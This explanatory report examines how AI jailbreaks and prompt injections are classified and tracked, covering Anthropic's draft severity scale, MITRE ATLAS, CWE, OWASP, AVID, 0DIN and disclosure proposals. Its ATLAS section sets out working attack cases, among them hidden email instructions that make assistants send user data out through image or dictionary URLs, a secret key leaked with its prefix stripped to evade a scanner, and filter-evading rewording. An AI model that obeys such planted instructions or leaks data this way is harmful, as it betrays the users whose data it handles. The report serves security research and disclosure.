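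On 30 June 2026, Anthropic said it was drafting a common severity framework for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI in cyber defence. It cited CVSS as an example of the kind of agreed standard that jailbreaks lacked. It then published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below.

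Four scores determine the level.

| Criterion | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output would significantly speed up an expert attacker | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | One prompt works on the first or second try | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
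| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The assessor adds up the scores to get an initial level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the level but not lower it. For example, the assessor may raise it if a single output is dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak.

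The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. In Anthropic's worked example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, before any other tool could find the bug. Essentially the same behaviour would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it means a severity score can't replace an identifier. Log4Shell has been CVE-2021-44228 since Apache reserved the number, and it will keep that number however easy it becomes to find. A jailbreak could move from CJS-3 to CJS-0 in a year without anyone fixing it. Two unrelated jailbreaks could both be CJS-2, and someone who heard only the score would not know which technique it referred to, which models it affected or whether anyone had already reported it. A jailbreak score would need to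 be part of something like a CVE Record, where the severity score is one field alongside the identifier and the list of affected products.

The draft covers only cyberattacks, so its scale excludes a chatbot that explains how to make a poison through dialogue in a play, or one that reveals its hidden instructions. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent Claude from revealing its instructions, because the company publishes them itself. A developer that kept its instructions secret might reasonably regard the same behaviour as a loss of confidentiality.

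The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four criteria a reasonable start but finds that, like CVSS, they score a flaw without considering where the product is used. The same jailbreak might make a customer-service chatbot write something embarrassing and make an agent with access to a company's servers shut them down. The newsletter also describes how CISA stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for US federal agencies, because severity alone didn't show whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed to them.

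Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates. It suggests moving the work to an independent body and favours a scoring project at OWASP, a software security non-profit. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the concern is reasonable. The rule against lowering a score offers some protection, but much less if the developer also decides that capability gain is zero, because the other three scores then don't count. Anthropic's argument about the Amazon report was close to a claim of zero capability gain. The company's tests on other models are the right kind of evidence for such a decision, but an outside tester should be able to repeat them.

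### Self-interest and stated reasons

AI developers have several reasons to prefer a narrow scope. They like to advertise that their models withstand attack, and a public record of a successful jailbreak would undermine that claim. A written record could also help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability could discourage developers from documenting risks. They add that OpenAI supported a bill in April 2026 to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later retreated. Its support for the bill is evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that liability shaped its CVE policy.

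Becoming a CNA also gives a developer control over the release of CVE information within its scope, which Computer Weekly lists among the benefits MITRE offers. This creates a conflict of interest for every CNA that assigns CVE IDs to flaws in its own products. The CVE Program accepts the conflict because suppliers know their products best, and it provides a dispute process and CNAs of last resort as checks. These checks are weaker for jailbreaks of hosted models, which outsiders often can't reproduce once the developer has fixed them.

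The companies may be content with the rules out of self-interest, but their exclusions are close to what a disinterested CNA might decide. The CVE rules don't clearly treat a refusal policy as a security policy, and CNAs aren't supposed to number most ways around imperfect defences. Companies with nothing to hide about AI, such as Cloudflare, also exclude hosted services. And both OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to handling ordinary security flaws, which can be embarrassing too.

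It is a better explanation for the secrecy. The CVE rules don't require a developer to grade jailbreaks by an unpublished rubric, forbid researchers to mention a repaired one or leave reports unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could warn other affected developers and governments in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want a third party to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. A developer could accept these proposals and still believe that jailbreaks don't belong on the CVE List.

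## What do MITRE ATLAS, CWE and OWASP's lists record?

MITRE ATLAS records ways of attacking AI systems, CWE records types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, and OWASP's lists record the risks that developers should deal with first. All three cover prompt injection. Their entries mostly describe classes of problem, although people often name them as alternatives to CVE. A company can read in them how a hidden instruction in an email takes over an assistant, but not whether the assistant it has installed has that flaw. The main exception is a set of case studies in ATLAS, which name products but are too few to serve as a list of vulnerabilities.

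### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how attackers behave on ordinary computer networks. Both divide an attack into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. ATLAS also lists mitigations, and its case studies break attacks into numbered steps, each labelled with a technique.

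The catalogue is growing quickly, as a comparison of MITRE's *Updates* (2025) with MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July 2026 release, shows.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, and by July 2026 their numbering had reached AML.CS0067. Many of the additions concern AI agents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a joint project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now publishes a new release of ATLAS every month.

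ATLAS lists prompt injection as technique AML.T0051, with three sub-techniques. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person using the model. In an indirect one, the model reads the attacker's instructions from another source, such as a website or database. A user's action or a system event sets off a triggered injection, which often targets agents.

ATLAS lists jailbreaks as their own technique, AML.T0054. MITRE describes nine common strategies, one of which is to ask for forbidden content as part of a story or screenplay, such as poison instructions written as dialogue in a play. The definition also includes changing the weights of a downloadable model so that it stops refusing. Someone who does this changes only their own copy, so it is hard to see what a CVE Record would list as the vulnerable product.

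MITRE files jailbreaks under two tactics, defence evasion and privilege escalation. This is weak support for the argument that a model's refusals are a security policy. MITRE does treat refusals as a defence that an attacker evades, but ATLAS also includes a lot of attacker behaviour that exploits no flaw, such as the sub-technique of reading a target company's research in academic journals.

### What gets into ATLAS

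MITRE's ATT&CK accepts only techniques that real attackers have used, not hypothetical ones or those seen only in a lab. ATLAS is less strict and draws on real-world observations, demonstrations by security teams and academic research, according to MITRE's introduction to the project, *ATLAS*. Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies, and Cunningham and Dotter report that new submission tools have made this easier.

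Since September 2025, MITRE has graded the evidence for each technique. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" if a security team has shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 release, jailbreaks and direct prompt injection are "Realized", but indirect prompt injection is only "Demonstrated".

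CVE's record is almost the reverse. Microsoft has assigned CVE IDs to indirect injections such as EchoLeak, but no well-known CVE Record covers a jailbreak. The two patterns can differ because whether a flaw meets the CVE definition of a vulnerability doesn't depend on how much criminals use it.

### Case studies that name products

The case studies are the part of ATLAS most like a vulnerability database. In AML.CS0059, researchers sent a Microsoft 365 user an email that looked like ordinary business text, and Copilot's search system took it in automatically. When the user later asked Copilot for something, it retrieved the email, followed the instructions in it and gathered sensitive information from the user's account. Copilot then put that information into an image's web address, and the user's software sent it to the researchers' server by trying to load the image.

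The attack appears to be EchoLeak. MITRE's case study has 12 steps, while Microsoft's CVE description is one sentence, so a security team that wants to understand or imitate the attack would learn much more from the case study.

AML.CS0066 describes a similar attack on ChatGPT. The researchers hid instructions in an email, for example as white text on a white background, and ChatGPT read them when the user asked it to summarise the inbox. ChatGPT wasn't allowed to build web addresses from a user's data, so the researchers supplied a dictionary of ready-made addresses, one for each character and position. ChatGPT then spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in turn.

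In both cases, the email had no effect until a user's ordinary request led the assistant to read it. But MITRE labels this step "triggered" for Copilot and "indirect" for ChatGPT, so someone who searched for one sub-technique would miss the other case. Both labels are defensible, and classes often overlap in this way, which is one reason they work badly as names for particular flaws.

The jailbreak label is even broader. In AML.CS0067, researchers tested Claude Code Action, which runs Claude automatically on GitHub projects. They put instructions in GitHub content that Claude would read and presented the task as a compliance review. Claude read a secret key from its environment, removed the standard prefix and revealed the rest. GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets didn't recognise the key without its prefix.

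MITRE classes the step that got past Claude's refusal as a jailbreak. The refusal protected a secret, so bypassing it caused a clearer loss of confidentiality than getting a model to give instructions for making poison. A CNA that rejected everything called a jailbreak would therefore reject some flaws that fit the CVE definition well.

Jailbreaks can also do serious harm without any such loss. According to AML.CS0057, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to reach the Azure OpenAI Service and sold access to others. The group reworded blocked prompts until they passed the filters, and buyers made nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities. The owners of the stolen credentials also lost money. ATLAS can describe all of this as one attack, including the harm to people who had never used the service. A CVE Record would need a particular exploitable weakness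 in the product, and the stolen credentials alone wouldn't be one.

Another case study involves even less of a flaw. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million queries, then trained their own models on the answers. Claude may have answered every query as Anthropic intended, and the problem was who was asking and why.

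Because ATLAS records attacks, MITRE can publish a case while people still disagree about whether it involved a vulnerability. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case in Ray, software for running AI workloads across many computers. Ray let people submit jobs without checking whether they had permission. Security scans left this out because people disputed whether it was a feature or a vulnerability. Over seven months, unknown attackers stole sensitive information and used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked computing at almost $1 billion.

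The Ray case is a good argument for recording disputed problems somewhere, but also for not relying on ATLAS to do it. The ATLAS case study came after the attacks, and the victims had needed an alert from their scanners.

An ATLAS case study usually can't replace a CVE Record, even when it names a product. It is organised around what the attacker did, and may omit which versions are vulnerable and whether an update fixes them. ATLAS also covers few flaws. It has fewer than 70 case studies, and not all of them involve a flaw in an AI product, while Maugeri's classifier found about 670 CVE Records involving attacks on AI.

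A model's name may not identify the right file. In ATLAS case study AML.CS0065, researchers at Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found references to Hugging Face models whose original owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a malicious model under the old model's name. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services then fetched the replacement. A warning that gives only a model's name could apply to the safe original or the malicious replacement, so any record of a bad model should include the file's hash.

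### What MITRE's incident scheme makes public

Through its AI Incident Sharing scheme, launched in September 2024, MITRE also collects reports of incidents, many of which never become public case studies. MITRE (2024) said the scheme covers "attacks or accidents" involving AI systems, so a report doesn't have to involve an attacker. Colter and colleagues list the information that can help others defend themselves: the affected model or other AI component, the system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident. MITRE based the report format on STIX, a standard that security tools already use to exchange information about threats.

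The scheme lets a community of trusted contributors submit and receive reports. Christina Liaghati of MITRE told IT Brew (2024) that MITRE removes identifying details, so companies needn't worry about their reputations. The form also has few required fields, to make reporting easier.

Colter and colleagues compare the scheme to CVE and to an aviation programme for sharing safety data. The aviation comparison is more accurate, because CVE is useful for letting anyone look up a product by name, while this scheme removes names and restricts who can see the reports. Those conditions are sensible for a company that has just been attacked and might otherwise report nothing. But another company that uses the same assistant can't look up the incident unless it is a member, and even then it may not learn which product was involved.

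An incident also isn't a vulnerability. If attackers used one flaw against 40 companies, there could be 40 incident reports and one CVE ID. With product names removed from the reports, it might be hard to tell that all 40 incidents had the same cause.

Some incidents do reach the public. MITRE (2023) cites a submitted case study in which attackers fooled a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system and caused losses of more than $77 million. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since published its first "rapid response report", a quicker analysis of a major AI security incident. These publications help people learn from serious attacks, but they aren't a complete record because MITRE chooses which attacks to write about.

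### Weakness types for AI

CWE lists more than 900 types of weakness, and only a few are specific to AI. The oldest of these dates from 2018. Most of the others were added after the CWE Program, which MITRE also runs, set up an AI working group in 2024.

| Entry | Added | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | 2018 | A product relies on automated recognition but doesn't properly handle inputs altered to fool it |
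| CWE-1426 | July 2024 | A product doesn't properly check what a generative model produces |
| CWE-1427 | November 2024 | A product builds prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | September 2025 | A product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

These entries are mostly about products that use a model. CWE-1427, for example, covers a mistake in how a product builds a prompt. This is close to NVIDIA's view that the application is usually at fault. But if David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, nearly every application that gives a language model outside text has this weakness to some degree, and the entry can't be used to tell the dangerous ones from the rest.

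CWE-1426 covers outputs that break a product's intended security, privacy or content policy. A chatbot that writes an explicit story against its maker's rules could therefore have this weakness, even though a CNA might reasonably say that no security policy was involved. CWE has no dedicated entry for jailbreaks. Someone classifying one would probably choose CWE-1426 or CWE-1427, but neither describes a model whose training to refuse has failed.

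MITRE can list AI weaknesses while people still dispute whether models should get CVE IDs, because adding a weakness type requires much less than assigning a CVE ID. The CWE Program has to agree that a kind of mistake exists, that it can lead to vulnerabilities and that no existing entry describes it well. It doesn't have to name a supplier, find the affected versions or decide who should fix anything. A CWE entry covers only the "weakness" part of the CVE definition of a vulnerability, and a CNA still has to establish the rest.

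CWE-1434 covers model settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words. A developer can learn from the entry that a high temperature may make a medical assistant less reliable. But to give a particular assistant a CVE ID, a CNA would still have to decide how many errors were too many and how someone could exploit them.

The new entries make the CVE List more useful. NIST's analysts chose a poorly fitting entry for the Proofpoint flaw, but a CNA can now assign CWE-1427 to a prompt injection, and a researcher can search for every record filed under that entry. The new entries also weaken the argument that AI behaviour is too strange for security classifications, but not NVIDIA's argument, which is about which product a CVE Record should name.

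### OWASP's lists and scoring system

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications is meant to help developers decide which risks to address first. Volunteers compile it largely from expert opinion. For the first edition, in 2023, they wrote up 43 possible threats and reduced them to ten through several rounds of voting. An entry's position therefore reflects how important the participants thought it was, which may differ from how often attacks happen. Participants can also consider dangers that haven't yet produced many reported incidents.

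OWASP published the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in November 2024, with prompt injection in first place. OWASP classifies jailbreaking, in which an attacker gets a model to disregard its safety rules, as a form of prompt injection. ATLAS lists the two separately. The distinction matters for CVE because if a company reports 30 "prompt injections" in OWASP's sense, some might be leaks of customers' mail that clearly deserve CVE IDs, while others might be jailbreaks that only made a chatbot swear.

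One scenario in OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* has no attacker. A company hides an instruction in a job description to catch applications written by AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction uses a language model to improve an application, and the model follows the instruction. This is worth warning developers about, but it would be a poor candidate for a CVE ID because nobody has exploited anything. The 2025 list also includes misinformation, such as invented facts, which the CVE Program's AI working group excluded as poor responses.

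The list has an entry for "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for applications built around agents. Its first entry is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes an agent's goal, for example with instructions hidden in a document. Those instructions could also fall under prompt injection on the other list.

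OWASP volunteers are also developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which the newsletter Resilient Cyber preferred to a scale run by AI developers. A 2025 draft averaged a flaw's CVSS score with a second score for features of the agent, such as its independence and access to tools, then adjusted the result for how likely an attack was. This addresses the complaint that CVSS ignores how a product is used, but averaging can also lower a serious flaw's score. If a flaw scored 9 under CVSS and the agent scored 3, the average would be 6. The system also can't replace an identifier, because it only scores severity.

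### One hidden instruction under four schemes

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells the email assistant that follows a stranger's hidden instructions to forward its user's invoices. Versions 3.0 to 3.2 have this flaw, and version 3.3 fixes it by having the assistant ask the user before it sends anything to a new address.

ATLAS would record the attack as a sequence of techniques. The stranger hides the prompt (AML.T0068) and gets it into the inbox (AML.T0093). The assistant follows the prompt, which is an indirect injection (AML.T0051.001), uses its mail tool (AML.T0053) and sends out the data (AML.T0086). CWE would record the underlying mistake as CWE-1427. OWASP's 2025 list would class it as prompt injection, and possibly also as excessive agency, since the assistant could send mail without permission. The CVE Record would name Larkfield's assistant, list versions 3.0 to 3.2 as affected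 and link to the company's advisory.

| Scheme | Who might use it | What they could do | What they couldn't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A team testing its company's defences | Imitate each step, and consider mitigations such as asking for confirmation or restricting tools when untrusted text is present | Whether Larkfield's assistant is vulnerable |
| CWE | A programmer writing another assistant | Look for the same mistake in the new code | Which existing products contain it |
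| OWASP | A manager planning a new AI product | Set aside time to test for prompt injection | Which supplier's product needs an update |
| CVE | An administrator who runs version 3.2 | Match the version and install 3.3 | Much about how the attack works, if the description is short |

Suppose a researcher finds that version 3.3 doesn't ask for confirmation when the hidden text is in a calendar invitation. The ATLAS sequence, CWE type and OWASP category could all stay the same, but Larkfield would need a new CVE ID or an update to the old record, and the administrator would need to know that 3.3 is no longer safe. A similar flaw in a rival assistant's own code would also fit the existing classes but need its own CVE ID.

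MITRE could publish the Larkfield attack as an ATLAS case study, which would name the product. An administrator who happened to read it would know to investigate. But a scanner that matches installed versions against CVE Records wouldn't raise an alert, and MITRE wouldn't have to add another case study when the calendar problem appears.

The jailbreak that asks for poison instructions as dialogue in a play fits this pattern too, except that it may have no CVE Record. ATLAS describes the strategy, and OWASP covers it as a form of prompt injection. A developer can use both to plan tests, but a company choosing between two chatbots can't use them to find out which chatbot gave the instructions, when it did so, or whether its developer has since made the jailbreak harder. More detailed classes wouldn't help, because the company needs a record of a particular product's failure. The AI Vulnerability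 Database and other registries built for AI flaws try to provide such records.

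## Have registries built for AI flaws filled the gap?

Registries built for AI flaws have filled part of the gap. They publish records of dozens of jailbreaks, which have no well-known CVE Record, so people can refer to a particular technique. But none yet lets a company look up its chatbot to see whether a known flaw still works. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has paused new vulnerability records because people disagree about what an AI vulnerability is. A similar project that the CVE Board discussed in 2023 seems to be dormant, and Mozilla's 0DIN withholds about nine in ten of its records from the public.

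### What AVID numbers

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, runs AVID, which opened with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. At the time, AVID compared its vulnerabilities to CVE entries. AVID's *Database*, the current list, defines a report as one concrete occurrence of a failure, with supporting evidence, and a vulnerability as a failure that recurs. If a tester gets a chatbot to write dialogue for a play that explains how to make a poison, the test results could become a report. If testers found the same failure in many models, AVID could describe the pattern in a vulnerability record.

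This makes AVID's idea of a vulnerability broader than CVE's. A vulnerability need not belong to one supplier's product, and nobody has to exploit it. AVID's original taxonomy covers security, ethics and performance. A jailbreak would presumably come under security, a hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men under ethics, and a chatbot that invents court cases under performance. The CVE Program would reject most of the ethics and performance cases because they involve no attacker. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the taxonomy has an "Effect" view for auditors assessing a system's risks and a "Lifecycle" view for developers building one.

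AVID relaunched in early 2026 with 277 new reports. Majumdar wrote in *What's New in AVID* that the database would now cover only general-purpose AI, including downloadable models, hosted assistants, developer tools and agents. A flaw in a specialised spam filter like Proofpoint's, which the CVE Board used as its example of a machine-learning vulnerability, would probably no longer fit. AVID's security, ethics and performance taxonomy became one of several that people can apply to the same records, alongside CVSS scores and ATLAS techniques.

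AVID also temporarily stopped adding vulnerabilities. Majumdar wrote that the community had not agreed on a definition of an AI vulnerability and that AVID wanted to help develop one. In the meantime, AVID is accumulating evidence without new records to group it.

The 2026 list has 251 reports numbered up to AVID-2026-R0253 (two numbers are missing), and they come from very different places.

| Kind of report | Number | Example |
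|---|---|---|
| Copies of CVE Records | 93 | CVE-2024-10830, a file-access bug in the AI tool DB-GPT |
| Automated tests of one model, Kimi-K2 | 88 | Prompts written in Morse code |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections without a CVE ID in the title | 67 | "Hex Recipe Book", a jailbreak of several models |
| Other reports | 3 | A misconfigured database that exposed secret keys |

So more than a third of these reports cover flaws that already had a CVE ID. Some have little visible connection to AI. For example, AVID-2026-R0040 concerns a flaw in Microsoft Account that let attackers gain extra privileges.

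The Kimi-K2 reports come from garak, a scanner that sends a model batches of test prompts. AVID gives each test its own number, so 15 reports cover different ways of encoding text, such as Morse code and Braille. AVID later gave new numbers to many of the same tests for models from Mistral and OpenAI. A jailbreak tactic, by contrast, gets one number even if it works on several companies' models. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws the database covers, because a developer might deal with all 15 encodings in one round of retraining.

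The garak report titles also don't show how the model performed. They state only that garak evaluated Kimi-K2 with a particular test, so someone who saw 88 reports about one model might wrongly assume it had 88 serious failures.

### One AVID entry, field by field

AVID-2026-R0077 is close to the jailbreak that asks for poison instructions as dialogue in a play. AVID's list has four fields for it.

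| Field | Entry | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Report ID | AVID-2026-R0077 | The R marks a report. The year is that of AVID's numbering, since AVID-2026-R0001 concerns a flaw from 2024 |
| Description | Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Screenplay Deception" Tactic | The technique uses a screenplay and affects more than one model |
| Report type | Measurement | Somebody tested the technique and recorded data and a metric |
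| Date reported | 19 February 2026 | Most of the other jailbreaks have the same date, so it may reflect a batch of imports and not when someone found the technique |

AVID has four report types, in increasing order of quantitative evidence. An "issue" rests on one or a few examples, and an "advisory" on several incidents that someone has assessed qualitatively. A "measurement" has data and a metric. A "detection" is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test has marked as critical. None of the 251 reports is a detection. The scale still distinguishes a single screenshot from a proper test, and a CVE Record has no standard field for that distinction.

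A row in the list is only a summary. AVID's older documentation describes full records with details of the model, measures of harm, test results and any mitigations. But this entry's affected products are listed only as "Multiple Model", so a company can't find it by searching for its own chatbot. The list also has no column for the developer's reply or for a version in which the technique stopped working.

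Like the screenplay, two neighbouring entries, "Show Character Role-Playing" and "Story Teller", appear to hide a request in fiction. It's unclear from the titles whether these are three techniques or three wordings of one. A vulnerability record could have clarified this, but AVID isn't publishing new ones.

### How AVID checks a report

Pispa and Halunen, who compared ways of classifying AI vulnerabilities, say that in theory anyone can submit a flaw to AVID and get a generic ID. According to AVID's documentation, submissions follow a set format, and AVID then vets and curates them. An AVID ID requires less than a CVE ID because nobody has to show that a supplier's security policy covers the behaviour.

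Long forms put off many of AVID's early contributors, so at the relaunch AVID released software that imports ATLAS case studies, NVD entries and test results. One feature uses an AI agent to turn the contents of any web address into a report ready to submit. This should help AVID keep up, but it makes vetting more important, because an agent can produce a neat report from a mistaken blog post.

Developers have no set role in AVID's process. *FLARE-AI*, the 2026 paper on reporting AI flaws, surveyed 12 reporting systems, and AVID was one of four that did not coordinate reports with other organisations. A developer's refusal therefore can't delay an AVID number, which is useful when reporting jailbreaks. But AVID may never learn that the developer has fixed the flaw or disputes the report.

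AVID was active in the spring of 2026. Its report numbers for the year had passed R0320, with reports dated 10 March, and Majumdar promised a release every one or two weeks.

### The project the CVE Board noticed

In December 2023, the CVE Board discussed the Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures project, or LVE, as a "CVE-like" programme. Members asked the CVE Secretariat to contact LVE informally, find out what it did and see how the two programmes might work together. They also asked whether the CVE rules needed changes "to be more inclusive".

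The LVE Project aimed to replace anecdotes with records others could check. Each entry was to include the exact prompt, model version and settings that produced the failure. Contributors prepared entries with a command-line tool and submitted them as pull requests on GitHub.

A record of the exact prompt and model version would have answered several of the objections to counting jailbreaks. Another tester could repeat the experiment for as long as the developer kept that version available. But a record with the exact prompt is also a working attack. Publishing it may be harmless if the prompt produces an insult, but a public registry could hardly publish a prompt that produces instructions for a chemical weapon.

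LVE seems to have stopped. Good First Issue's *lve-org/lve*, a page on an open-source project tracker, shows 19 open issues and dates the last change to LVE's code to 12 March 2024, three months after the Board's discussion. The website is still online and work may resume, but a list of language model flaws that omits two years of new models is mainly of historical interest.

### 0DIN pays for reports and hides most of them

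Mozilla runs 0DIN (0Day Investigative Network), a bug bounty for generative AI that covers many companies' models. 0DIN is still active and last updated its terms on 2 October 2026. It pays $500 to $15,000 per report, depending on the flaw's impact, the report's quality and whether someone else submitted the flaw earlier.

0DIN's prices show how it ranks flaws. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $15,000 for working out a model's weights or details of its architecture, $5,000 for injecting harmful material into the data a model uses or produces, and $2,500 for escaping the restricted environment in which a model runs code. Getting past a model's refusals earns $500 to $1,000. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, but only for universal jailbreaks, whereas 0DIN's price covers much more ordinary ones.

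0DIN's *Public Disclosures* includes a jailbreak that replaces letters with umlauted ones and inserts line breaks. The record describes the technique in general terms, classes it as a low-severity guardrail jailbreak with a maximum score of 45, and has a field for the affected models. Developers could reasonably use the record as a template for public notices, because it identifies the technique without supplying a prompt.

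0DIN's disclosures page gave totals of 92 public records and 790 hidden ones, so the public could see only about 10%. 0DIN's customers get "hundreds of days of early access" to the rest. Some delay makes sense while developers work on fixes, and 0DIN states that vendors use the same reports to patch their systems. But selling early access gives 0DIN a commercial reason to keep a record hidden after the flaw is fixed. A company that doesn't subscribe can't tell whether a hidden record concerns its chatbot.

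0DIN and AVID can both hold a record of the same technique, because AVID lists 0DIN's jailbreak scans among its sources. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* named six techniques from 0DIN's bounty for the first time, including "Hex Recipe Book" and "Placeholder Injection". All six also appear in AVID as separate reports. The names match in these cases, so a person can connect the records, but only if both organisations keep the same wording. CVE set out to replace this reliance on matching names in 1999.

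### Harms in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database records events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It could include a case where a hiring model rejected qualified applicants, even if no one yet knew why. A jailbreak that a researcher found privately and the developer then fixed would not normally qualify.

According to AVID, the incident database collects failures of deployed systems, while AVID also collects details that testers can reproduce, including the particular model and dataset. In practice the two overlap, because the incident database's form also accepts vulnerabilities and hazards, according to the survey in *FLARE-AI*. The form requires only seven fields and allows anonymous reports, which suits members of the public who have seen something go wrong.

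An incident number is good evidence that a problem matters outside a laboratory, but it is less useful for finding the fault. Someone still has to investigate whether, for example, the same biased model is behind complaints at several employers or one employer misused a model that worked as intended.

| Registry | What it records | Sign of activity | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Evidence of a failure | Reports dated March 2026 | No new vulnerability records |
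| LVE | A prompt that makes a particular model version fail | No code changes after March 2024 | Seems dormant |
| 0DIN | Techniques that researchers submit for payment | Terms updated in October 2026 | About 90% of records are hidden |
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near misses | *FLARE-AI* surveyed its reporting form in 2026 | The cause may be unknown |

Other lists include the *Language Model Security Database* from Promptfoo, a company that makes AI testing tools. It had 959 research findings in July 2026. CVE-AI's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models* describes a catalogue for openly available models. Despite its name, the catalogue is separate from the CVE List.

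### A list of flaws instead of vulnerabilities

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which would avoid the argument over what counts as a vulnerability by numbering flaws instead, in a list called Common Flaws and Exposures. As an example of what the existing system misses, they cite a weakness that the security company Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's malware detector. The weakness never got a CVE ID, although CERT/CC published a note about it.

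The proposal defines a flaw by a model's intended purpose and scope, so each developer would state these in an extended model card. Suppose a developer states in the card that its chatbot won't explain how to make poisons, but a researcher gets the instructions as dialogue in a play. An automated check would try to reproduce the result. If the developer still disputed the report, an independent panel would decide.

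The researcher would not have to show that a refusal policy is a security policy, which is the hardest step under the CVE rules. The supplier would also lose some control over the decision. But a developer could still protect itself by writing a vague card, and would have the same reasons to do so as it has now. The proposal partly addresses this by letting the scope grow to include common uses the developer did not foresee. For example, if thousands of people used a letter-writing assistant for legal advice, the developer could no longer dismiss every invented court case as outside the product's purpose.

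Cattell and colleagues admit that machine learning lacks the supporting lists that make CVE useful, such as agreed names for products and weaknesses, but they point out that CVE also started without them. CPE, CWE and CVSS became established in the mid-2000s, years after the first CVE entries, and CWE succeeded by combining several earlier efforts. This is a fair reason for patience, though the early CVE List at least covered products whose versions people could identify.

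### One report for every developer

The next proposal focused on getting reports to the right people. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, introduced *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. The paper identifies three obstacles: AI has no culture of reporting flaws, few channels exist for reporting them, and outside testers lack legal protection.

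It recommends that testers submit flaw reports in a standard form and that developers run disclosure programmes that can handle flaws affecting many models. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center. If a jailbreak worked on eight companies' chatbots, a researcher could send one report to the centre, which would pass it to all eight. Myers reported in an article for Stanford University's AI institute that the team was discussing a pilot with partners. Longpre told him that the framework had to become "common and accepted practice".

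FLARE-AI, which Longpre helped build, puts much of this into practice. *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This wording is very close to the CVE definition, but the policy does not have to be about security, so a jailbreak easily qualifies.

A reporter answers a few questions, and the form then shows only the fields that apply. There can be up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The system suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report and produces a file that their software can read. This could save a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more.

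FLARE-AI could also improve the reports. Developers told its designers they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, but most existing forms collect only the model's name. A report that names only "Claude" could refer to any of several models, used on Anthropic's website or in another company's code editor.

At its launch on 1 July 2026, however, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Its designers consulted 49 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but being consulted is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to act on reports. They describe FLARE-AI as a link between existing systems, not a replacement for them. It makes reports easier to send and leaves recipients to assign the ID numbers.

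### Changing the arrangements CVE already has

Palo Alto Networks would rather extend the existing system, and has asked the CVE Program to cover backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It also supports an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan. The centre would share information about threats to AI with operators of US critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. It could warn them quickly about a malicious model, but its warnings would go to members, so they wouldn't replace a vulnerability number that anyone can look up.

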